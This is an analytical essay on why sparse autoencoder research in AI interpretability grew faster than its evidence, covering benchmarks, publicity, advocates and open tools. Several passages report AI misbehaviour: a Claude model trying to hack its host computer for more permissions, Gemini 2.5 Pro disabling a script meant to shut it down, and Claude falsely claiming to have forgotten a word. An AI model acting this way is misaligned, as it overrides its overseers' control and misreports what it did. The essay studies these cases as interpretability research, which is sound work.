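In the easier version of the invented data, all 3,200 true features were equally common. A feature counted as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, and a BatchTopK SAE recovered three features. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK's share fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%. All four designs explained about 71% of the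 variance in the data, so their squared reconstruction error was about 29% of the error from always guessing the average.

SAEs with decent reconstruction scores had almost any level of success at finding the features people wanted. The features they did find were nearly all the most common ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a rare and dangerous concept.

TopK did well partly because the researchers set it to keep 20 latents, the average number of features active in the data. Nobody knows that number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment on synthetic data, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents and 23.4% when it kept 50.

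On Gemma 2 2B, the impaired SAEs came close to the normal ones on every standard measure. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing a latent changes one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. In one of the impaired designs, each direction started at random and could then move, as long as its cosine with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from learning, so the designs with fully frozen parts are cleaner tests. The result still weakens the case for these scores, which were supposed to distinguish a learned dictionary from a mostly arbitrary one.

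### Whether there was anything to untangle

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a model's neurons are too tangled to read directly, which Cammarata disputes in a 2026 essay. Cammarata worked with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, on the 2019 studies that gave the field its best-known example of superposition. In an image model called InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons, seemingly because the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

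Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit. If the network had stored the car there for later use, some later neuron should read out that combination, and Cammarata found none that does. It was also the only such circuit the two ever saw.

As a further check, Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary architectural improvements that others had since developed for different reasons. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

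In Cammarata's early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the neurons, counting positive and negative activity separately, seemed to have one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent oddities came from a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

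In 2023, one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they were much more readable than neurons, but that comparison used a one-layer model. If neurons in large modern models are mostly readable, the comparison was a poor guide to where SAEs would be needed. Ye and colleagues had reached a compatible result in 2025, finding the built-in memory units of transformers nearly as interpretable as SAE latents.

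Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much of a neuron's weak activity the reader examines. The language-model figures also measure readability, which proved so unreliable as evidence for SAEs, and they need the same check against an untrained network. The retraining of InceptionV1 is stronger evidence because it changed only one thing and the tangle disappeared, but it concerns an image model. Even if the essay is correct, SAEs would keep the uses already found for them, since an auditor can use a list of readable directions whether or not the neurons are readable too.

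### When growth ran ahead

Growth outpaced evidence most clearly from October 2023 to the end of 2024. Three large laboratories built SAEs for their own models and researchers produced a series of new designs, but there were only a few isolated comparisons on practical tasks. The resources needed for testing don't fully explain the delay. Ordinary probes were an old method that needed little compute, and Anthropic's first paper had already included a random-network control. But both of the main probing studies used SAEs that DeepMind had released in the summer of 2024, so some of the growth helped make the tests possible.

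From January to June 2025, testing largely caught up with the growth of dictionary learning, at least for tasks where the researcher knows the concept in advance. DeepMind announced its change in research direction together with its results.

Published work kept growing after that, to 53 studies in 2025 and 66 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Part of this growth came from 2024 projects that took time to get through peer review. Another part was a response to the tests, including the critical papers themselves and attempts to fix the faults they found. Growth looks further ahead of the evidence in newer areas. Lamsiyah and colleagues count one study mainly about speech or combined text and images in 2025 and 11 in 2026, and they caution that findings from these studies may not carry over to text-only models.

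Discovery is now the best-supported use of SAEs, but it still has no equivalent of the 113 probing tasks. Even for prediction and control, it isn't settled how much of an SAE's success or failure depends on the dictionary and how much depends on how researchers choose latents and decide when to intervene. In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues were still proposing the experiment that would separate the two effects by giving SAEs and simpler methods the same labels and the same amount of tuning.

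## Narrative appeal

Narrative appeal is the attraction of a story about what a method will one day do, and of an image that makes the method easy to grasp. Through most of 2024, researchers working on dictionary learning had readable latents but very few comparisons with simpler methods. They also had a good story, in which people look inside an AI, see what it is thinking and notice when it is lying.

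A theory of impact describes the same future as a series of steps that can fail. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls it a theory of change and advises researchers to pair one with a task they can measure. For an SAE that detects deception, the four steps might be that the SAE has a latent for deception, that the latent is active when the model deceives someone and not otherwise, that it still works in situations unlike the SAE's training text, and that it does better than an ordinary probe. If each step had a 60% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 13% chance, which someone who had heard only the ending couldn't calculate.

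A demonstration shows something a method does now. It can be real evidence, but people can also use it to illustrate an agenda's story, which makes it easy to treat the demonstration's success as support for the story.

The story is a non-evidential driver by the counterfactual test, because anyone could have told it before the first SAE existed, and it would have been just as appealing if SAEs had found nothing in Claude.

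### Images and promised endings

Anthropic has used several metaphors to describe its work to the public. It announced the May 2024 results under the title "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model" and compared the jump from its one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet with going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it called its newer tools a kind of "AI microscope" and their findings "AI biology". A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind".

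These images help outsiders understand the aim, but they also bring in assumptions. People can check a microscope by pointing it at something they already know, but nobody has a list of a model's real features to check a dictionary against. Anthropic acknowledged other limits when it introduced the microscope image. Even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools. A person also needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

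The mind-reading image also suggests fixing a model by finding the bad thought and removing it. Astral Codex Ten describes a case where this went wrong. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions, and that latents for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. Suppressing those latents made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them in thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

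The ending Anthropic offered in a May 2024 announcement was that researchers might one day monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving the user. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the announcement, gave a glimpse of this. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When they set that latent to twice its usual maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it can't really forget things. The result is striking, but the researchers had chosen a prompt that reliably produced a falsehood, so it does not show that the latent would have revealed a lie they didn't already know about.

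### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the latent most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge turned up very high. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) saved a recipe from the model that involved pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. Anthropic withdrew the model after 24 hours.

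Anthropic said it wanted people to see the impact its interpretability work could have, so it is fair to treat the release as publicity. But the demonstration could also have failed, since turning up the latent might have done nothing or produced gibberish. Templeton and colleagues also made a small comparison with a simpler method. For a few concepts, they took the same handful of examples they had used to find a latent and built a direction by subtracting the model's internal states on one set of examples from those on the other. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This is some evidence that SAEs work better than the simpler method when examples are scarce, though the researchers were unsure whether the advantage would matter in practice.

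The demonstration was less informative about what the latent stands for. A LessWrong reader pointed out in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that when the latent is active, the text is typically irrelevant to the bridge, by Anthropic's own automated ratings. Only the strongest activations, which the reader put at under a tenth of the total, fit the name. One reply was that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but an alarm based on the latent would still miss some real cases at a high threshold and go off constantly at a low one.

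Anthropic also told the public that it could use the same techniques on latents related to deception or dangerous code, and described the bridge edit as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Five months later, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more carefully on 29 latents related to social bias and politics. Turning up a latent for awareness of gender bias also raised the model's score for age bias by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a latent for immigration shifted them by only 4%. In preliminary experiments, changing the prompt was about as precise. Two latents for neutrality and balance did reduce bias across nine categories. Anthropic called the results mixed and concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The original description was accurate about the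 edit to the activations, but the effects on behaviour were often imprecise.

### Press and policy

Journalists mostly repeated the image. Axios's *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted the company's phrase "first ever detailed look" near the top. A legal trade publication went further with the headline *Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), although Templeton and colleagues had called their research "very preliminary" in their paper's introduction.

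The story also reached people who write policy. Fedor Ryzhenkov and Dmitrii Volkov, of the research group Palisade, turned their notes from discussing the paper with policymakers and think tanks into an explainer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* called interpretability "the AI equivalent of an MRI", citing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many policymakers already worried that AI systems were "black boxes", and a method for looking inside sounds like an answer to that worry, whatever its error rate. The US Senate's *Roadmap for AI Policy*, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, raised the question of whether companies with such systems were complying with existing laws.

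### The taste for elegant methods

Researchers know the technical limits better than journalists do, but they can also favor techniques for their appeal. In its 2025 review, Google DeepMind's team noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques that are intellectually satisfying, and thought this often led to poor decisions. Dictionary learning seems likely to attract this bias because it offers one general way to analyze any internal state, instead of a separate probe for each concept.

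The team's example was an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and did not need to examine its internals. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

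Taste can also lead to good work. The same review describes Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic as unusually successful at following its curiosity and only later looking for a task to confirm what it had found. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) writes that he loves how the thrill of discovery in the field often outweighs practical applications. DeepMind's admission is one team's self-report, so it is weak evidence about other teams. But elegance would attract people to dictionary learning whether or not it outperformed a probe, so it counts as a non-evidential driver.

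### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, a researcher who had written a long series of posts on making interpretability useful to engineers, tried to measure the gap between promise and result. On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper would contain. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists all ten, and Casper graded them in *EIS XIII* (2024).

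| What the paper might include | Casper's probability | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether a latent's examples fit together | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked proof of concept for some useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, and doing it competitively | 25% | No |
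| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE and beating standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through an SAE | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to flag abnormal inputs | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that disturbs the SAE's latents | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a bug absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had hand-picked | 5% | No |

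Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability in the table. The total was −0.74, because the probabilities add up to 3.74 expected accomplishments and three happened.

The score is a weak measure of disappointment. If the seven less likely items were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. That was also the single most likely outcome, as Casper more or less acknowledged. Some of the missing items, such as the fine-tuning method, would not have been interpretability at all in Casper's view. The market asked whether at least eight of the ten would happen by late May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to no, but a yes would have required five of the seven unlikely items, so this is weak evidence too.

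In the table, which items the paper completed matters more than the total. It did the three things that earlier interpretability papers had already done, and none of those that would have shown SAEs to be competitive with other techniques.

Casper then made a more serious charge, that Anthropic's recent interpretability work might be better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work. Safety washing is presenting work as a contribution to safety to gain credit with the press, governments or the public. Casper's evidence was that the paper's headline claims were too general, that it left out earlier work on how interpretability methods can mislead, that Anthropic doesn't put its work through peer review, and that employees promoted each new paper in much the same terms. Casper also thought Anthropic had arranged for a *New York Times* article to come out alongside the paper,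 but granted that the article included useful criticism. Casper still called the experiments brilliant and did not think SAE research was misguided.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One thought it was important to know whether the method worked on large models, and noted that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments but could not test this. The same reader thought eye-catching results helped build excitement about the field. Another argued that hype is a good way to attract criticism and expose flaws. Others shared some of Casper's concerns. One found the attention out of proportion to the paper, which lacked benchmarks, such as a test of whether changing a sycophancy latent altered scores on a sycophancy test. Another thought people had systematically overrated this team's work, and that this was a particularly bad habit in a field that aims to catch subtle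 and dangerous failures.

The evidence does not fully support the charge about motive. Researchers who sincerely believed in the method would also have promoted it, and a company interested only in credit would have had little reason to publish the mixed steering results in October. The charge about baselines is much better supported, since Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not rigorously evaluated their latents against other steering methods.

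### The a16z statement

Casper also blamed Anthropic's presentation for a false claim that had reached governments. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden in a letter, and later told the UK Parliament, that safety advocates often raise the "black box" problem but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack also signed the letter to Biden.

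*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts the responses to the claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who had made the same claim at a Senate forum, later acknowledged that it wasn't true. Carmack called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the letter.

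In the comments on Casper's post, readers argued that the error was a16z's alone, noting that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, had told the *New York Times* that there were many challenges left. But Olah's sentence went on to say that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The dispute is hard to settle because the sentence supports both a cautious and an optimistic reading. Casper conceded most of the point, but thought that broad claims about SAEs had contributed to the misconception, and that it was reasonable to ask researchers to write in a way that is hard to misuse.

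The a16z statement is poor evidence that Anthropic's story misled anyone. It named no research, so nobody can trace it to a particular paper, and it predates *Scaling Monosemanticity* by months. The firm was also using it to defend open-source models against safety rules, and would have found such a claim useful whatever interpretability researchers had written. The statement does show that people with other aims can borrow a story about opening the black box and present its future goal as already achieved.

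### Did the story outrun the results?

The argument that narrative appeal helped interpretability research grow has three premises. The first is that people heard a story about seeing inside models and catching deception. Anthropic's announcement and the headlines support this, although Anthropic wrote about what researchers "might" be able to do.

The results at the time fell well short of that story. Templeton and colleagues thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had. About 65% of the latents in their largest SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. They also cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. However, the method still worked when applied to a production model, and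 latents learned from text alone also responded to images. The response to images was the most encouraging sign for the third step in the theory of impact, which concerns unfamiliar situations.

The last premise is that the story, rather than the results, moved people to join or fund the agenda. This is the weakest premise, because nobody appears to have surveyed newcomers about their reasons. The 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten says that spirits were high after the 2023 papers and that tens of millions of dollars went into the field, but those papers contained results as well as a story. DeepMind's team was drawn to SAEs by hope for what the method might achieve, but a researcher can rationally pursue that kind of long shot.

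As defenders point out, the papers did state their limits. Anthropic ended its announcement by saying that "the work has really just begun" and that it still had to show its latents could improve safety. These caveats are a good answer to the accusation that the researchers were dishonest, but a much weaker one to the claim that narrative appeal helped the agenda grow. Most people learned of the work through a headline, a chatbot that kept bringing up a bridge or somebody else's summary, and never reached the limitations section late in a long paper.

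### When the story is right about the problem

A story can appeal to people because it correctly names an important problem, and some of the harshest judges of interpretability's results also support the field. Potts calls it critical for AI and would invest in it for the long term, but has no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability didn't help. The writers at If Anyone Builds It once urged a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability and would still do so, but they guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

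These positions are consistent because the importance of a problem and the quality of a method affect the expected gain separately. Suppose solving a problem is worth 100 units, and SAEs have a 5% chance of solving it and probes a 10% chance. Their expected gains are 5 and 10, so a project on another problem with an expected gain of 15 beats both. If a good story then persuades a researcher, correctly, that the first problem matters twice as much, the gains become 10 and 20. The researcher now has a good reason to switch to the first problem, but should use probes, because the problem's greater importance doesn't make SAEs any more likely to solve it.

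A story about why a problem matters is not evidence that a method solves it, even when the story is true. Breaking down a model's internal states would be just as important if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not work. DeepMind's team has criticized SAE research but still calls this task "clearly an important problem".

A problem's importance does carry over to a method when no other method can address the problem. Templeton and colleagues made this case for dictionary learning, citing the internal-conflict latent in the forgetting example, which they might not have predicted. SAEs have indeed done best at discovery since. But the uses Anthropic publicized in May 2024 mostly involved concepts people could already name, such as deception, bias and dangerous subject matter, so a probe was an alternative.

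## Influential advocates

An influential advocate is a person whose endorsement changes what other people work on. Two such advocates, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, appear repeatedly in accounts of how mechanistic interpretability grew.

Advocates can enlarge an agenda in three ways. Their endorsement is some evidence that a method works, because they know more about it than their listeners do. Well-known advocates also spread their ideas sooner than others can, and people can only take up ideas they have heard of. Finally, advocates can favor work on the agenda when they choose mentees, hire staff or review papers.

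An endorsement is weaker evidence for a method the more often the advocate endorses methods that fail. Suppose a researcher endorses 80% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. An outsider who gave a method a 20% chance of working should raise that to 50% on hearing the endorsement. But if the researcher invented the method, and inventors endorse 80% of their successes and 60% of their failures, the estimate should rise only to 25%. If ten of the researcher's students repeat the praise out of loyalty, the estimate should not rise further.

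Influential advocates can make an agenda grow regardless of its results, by drawing attention to a method or controlling research places. A newcomer who hears about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a year before hearing about probes, or who wins a place with an SAE researcher, will probably work on SAEs whichever method is better.

### Olah and Nanda

Olah was well known before the field had a name. At Google Brain and then at OpenAI, he contributed to DeepDream and other projects that made the workings of neural networks visible. While he was at OpenAI, another researcher wrote a forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, to give readers a "Chris Olah hat", meaning the ability to think from his perspective. People who had never met Olah could learn his outlook from the post.

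According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of OpenAI posts between 2020 and 2021. Several of the researchers behind the posts then moved to Anthropic, where they applied the approach to language models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls Olah one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding how neural networks work internally.

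Olah's work also drew in Nanda, the field's other main advocate. In September 2025, Nanda told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had found it "extremely depressing" to hear that nobody could understand neural networks. Then he came across Olah's results on image models, such as neurons that detected curves. Olah later became his boss at Anthropic.

Nanda made the field easier to enter with a popular guide in 2022. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, months before the first big SAE papers, he discussed why the work was worth doing. He also helped write the 2025 list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which reflected the judgement of many people, including Stephen Casper, who had criticised Anthropic's SAE work. Nanda has more direct control as a mentor in the MATS fellowship, where he supervises about eight people in each six-month round.

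Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's "charisma" and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". Garriga-Alonso knows the field well but did not follow the SAE boom at its height in 2024, so his account is partly a reconstruction. It is still plausible. If Nanda's groups were as large in 2024 as in 2025, he brought in about 16 people a year, when Anthropic estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. But Nanda's influence does not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI spent heavily on SAEs for their own models, because he ran neither team.

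Mentoring also produced evidence. A MATS project supervised by Google DeepMind's team found latents that distinguish people and places a model knows about from those it doesn't. A lack of mentors may also push people out. Daniel Tan, who left mechanistic interpretability, lists a shortage of good mentorship among the reasons, but thinks motivation was the biggest.

Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven such papers from before the SAE boom. They list eleven follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 paper, nearly all from 2024. The idea alone had not set off a rush, so the prominence of Olah's team probably helped. The comparison is loose, though, because language models had become far more capable by 2023 and Anthropic's latents were unusually readable.

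### A community and its word

The uses of the word "mechanistic" reflect how the field formed around people as well as methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings. The narrowest technical meaning is research that finds the causal steps by which a model turns an input into an output. A looser one covers any research that looks inside a model. People also use the word for whatever a particular community produces, or for interpretability research in general.

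Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In 2020 most interpretability work on images used these maps, and researchers increasingly doubted them. The distinction mattered much less when his colleagues turned to language in 2021, because NLP researchers had been probing models and analysing individual neurons for years.

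The newcomers brought a different culture. Many came from outside NLP or even machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where many NLP researchers never saw it.

In a 2022 guide, Nanda avoided strictly defining mechanistic interpretability and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Nanda classed activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state to see what changes, as mechanistic, but not the paper credited in the guide with the technique. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas remarked that the difference seemed to be mainly "the authors' social network".

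Saphra and Wiegreffe came from the older community and had reason to feel overlooked. They also sorted papers by the lead authors' background and networks, so networks would naturally explain the sorting. Nanda's inconsistent classification is better evidence, because he belongs to the other community and the inconsistency concerns a single technique.

Because the field formed around a few teachers, newcomers could miss earlier research. The reading lists in popular guides often began with work from 2021 or 2022. By then, NLP researchers had learned that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues later found much the same problem with SAE scores. Anthropic's team knew to run a random control, but a newcomer who started with the guides might not have.

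By 2024 the label "mechanistic interpretability" was attractive in itself, because students needed advisers, researchers needed grants, and charities had given the field millions of dollars. NLP researchers therefore began to apply the label to work they were already doing, so some of the field's apparent growth came from relabelling.

### The charge of "genius worship"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied to a post in which Nanda explained a change of mind. Hendrycks urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture" and gave the example of Olah, "a close friend of the inner circle". He added that the approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

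Hendrycks had some claim to foresight because he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) also argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole field rests on a flawed assumption. However, doubting a field in general is different from predicting that SAEs would perform worse than probes but prove useful for discovery.

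Hendrycks also advocated another approach, which reads and controls a model through its overall representations. In 2023 the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that a paper on this approach by Hendrycks and colleagues had ignored about five years of relevant work, so Olah's admirers were not the only ones who overlooked older research.

Many readers disagreed with the charge, which surprised Hendrycks. One thought it applied to society in general and that heroes are good for motivation. Another objected that a few people matter far more than everyone else and that recognising this was one of the forum's strengths, but agreed that the community undervalued simple baselines. In reply, the first reader distinguished a person's influence from the credit they get, and guessed that fame without much influence is more common than fame with it.

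If impact is very unequal, that is a good reason to read the most successful researchers first, but a weaker reason to trust their next idea. Olah and Cammarata, for example, may have misread the car circuit that helped make superposition famous. Judging how far to trust a prominent researcher's endorsement would require counting the failures that researcher also endorsed, and neither side offered a count. Hendrycks also gave no evidence that friendship, rather than respect for Olah's results, explained the deference.

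### When a star scientist dies

Economists have measured how much leading scientists shape their subfields by studying what happens after they die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

They started from the papers each star had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death. An algorithm then found the papers closest in subject, using titles, abstracts and keywords but not citations or co-authorship. Each set of related papers counted as one subfield. The researchers compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. They matched these on such things as the journal, the year and the star's age. Their model was

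$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 A_{it}T_i + f(\text{age}_{it}) + \delta_t + \gamma_i\right)$$

where *y* is the number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t*. *A* is 1 after the death, or after the matching date in a comparison subfield, and *T* is 1 if the subfield lost its star. The last three terms allow for the subfield's age, the calendar year and lasting differences between subfields. The effect of the death is β₂, which corresponds to a change of 100(e^β₂ − 1) per cent.

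| Papers counted | β₂ (standard error) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All except the star's own | 0.051 (0.029) | +5.2% |
| By people who had written papers with the star | −0.232 (0.057) | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | 0.082 (0.029) | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | 0.320 (0.081) | +38% |

The rise in total output is too uncertain to rely on, but the shift from collaborators to others is clear. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

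Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars could have kept them out by controlling grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel and three had been journal editors. The effect was also larger where the star had more citations, which fits this explanation. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they had moved their effort from other subfields.

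The study applies only partly to SAEs. The fall among collaborators suggests that a prominent person can hold a group together, as Nanda may do with his mentees. But a death also removes the star's own ideas and help, so that fall overstates the effect of a change of opinion. Outsiders also behaved differently, since NLP researchers moved towards the mechanistic label while its founders were still active. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields organised in other ways, and leave open whether they apply to industrial research, which made up much of the work on SAEs. They also suggest that a dominant leader could help a young field, as SAE research was, by giving it shared methods.

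### After Nanda changed his mind

Nanda's change of mind in 2025 provides a more direct, though rough, test. If his support had been driving the growth of SAE work, that work should have shrunk or at least slowed after his team moved away from basic SAE research that March.

The endorsement he withdrew was limited. In the September interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had gone from seeing a small chance that interpretability would be an enormous success to seeing a large chance that it would be a moderate one. He did not want people to cut investment in the field drastically. In December his team asked other researchers to test their work on concrete tasks and to try simple methods first, and he made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

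Opinion shifted after the March announcement, and Garriga-Alonso reports that people now say SAEs don't work. Two other teams had published discouraging results in the previous two months, which suggests that it mattered who delivered the message. Google DeepMind's team thanks Casper and several others who argued for a more practical approach before it did. However, the announcement included a new experiment and a decision to redirect the team's own work, which would have been persuasive from a less famous group too.

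Lamsiyah and colleagues' count of published studies rose from 53 in 2025 to a pace of about 85 a year in 2026. Some of these papers may have been delayed or critical, but 19 months is long enough for many projects started after the announcement to appear, and the count shows no sign that researchers retreated.

By contrast, Amodei published an essay in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement, calling for more work on interpretability and expressing hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Within days of the December statement by Nanda's team, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* challenged it. That same month DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the SAEs it had released in 2024, so it was still supplying tools for work that Nanda's team had made a lower priority.

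The three channels probably reverse at different speeds. An advocate can withdraw testimony in a day, but a mentor can change topics only for the next group of mentees, and people who have already learned a method don't forget it. For example, one of Nanda's best-known earlier papers explained how a small model did modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. He told 80,000 Hours that some people still study small algorithmic tasks, a style that was popular about three years earlier, although he no longer finds it very productive.

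Researchers can also follow an advocate out of an agenda too quickly. Garriga-Alonso thinks the turn against SAEs is an overcorrection. Potts, who has watched several unfashionable topics become central to AI, worries about steering people away from work that later proves important. Potts prefers to judge individual claims rather than dismiss whole areas.

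## Open tools and ready-made projects

After a famous researcher persuades a student to work on dictionary learning, the student still needs an SAE, a model to use it on and a question that fits into a few months. Open tooling, which includes released code, trained components, viewers and benchmarks, supplies all three and lets an outsider start a project with few resources.

Open tools help a research agenda grow regardless of its results, because they run just as well if the method doesn't work. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues deliberately impaired would load as easily as normal ones, and a student could browse their latents and write plausible descriptions for most of them.

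### Training an SAE or downloading one

Researchers needed this help more for SAEs than for rival methods. Anyone with some labelled examples can fit a probe, but SAEs can be "highly expensive and difficult to train", as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in *Gemma Scope* (2024). The paper gives enough detail to work out the cost of training one SAE with 131,072 latents on a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

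The team first ran the model on 8 billion tokens and saved the internal states at that layer, which filled about 100 tebibytes of disk. It then fed the states to the SAE in batches of 4,096, and each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPU chips. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the run takes about 24 hours if nothing goes wrong. The finished SAE is mostly two tables of 131,072 by 3,584 numbers.

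| | Train the SAE | Download it |
|---|---|---|
| Data to store | about 100 TiB | about 3.8 GB |
| Computing | eight TPU chips for a day, plus running the model on 8 billion tokens | none |
| Choosing the sparsity | a new run for each setting | pick from the versions on offer |

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the saved states alone would cost about $2,200 a month. A university group could afford that once, and a smaller model would need much less. But following a computation through a model takes SAEs at many layers, which very few groups could afford. Google DeepMind trained them at three places in every layer of two models, storing about 20 pebibytes of data and using over 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. When it announced the release, Google DeepMind (2024) also compared the computing power to that used to train Gemma 2 9B, and put it at about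 15%.

Because the SAEs can be downloaded, Google bears this cost instead of the user. Peirce's advice to run cheap trials early therefore favours SAEs for a student, although they are still one of the more expensive methods for the field as a whole.

### The main tools

TransformerLens, the oldest of the tools, is a code library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom that loads a language model and lets the user read or change its internal states as it runs. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the project to August 2022. Newcomers could read in the library's introduction that "you don't need large models or tons of compute". By May 2024, 954 people had starred it (roughly, bookmarked it) and 216 had made their own copies. Its *Gallery* lists research done with it, including Nanda's work on modular addition. TransformerLens isn't specific to SAEs and makes probing easier too,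 so it helps explain why mechanistic interpretability grew but not why so many newcomers chose dictionary learning.

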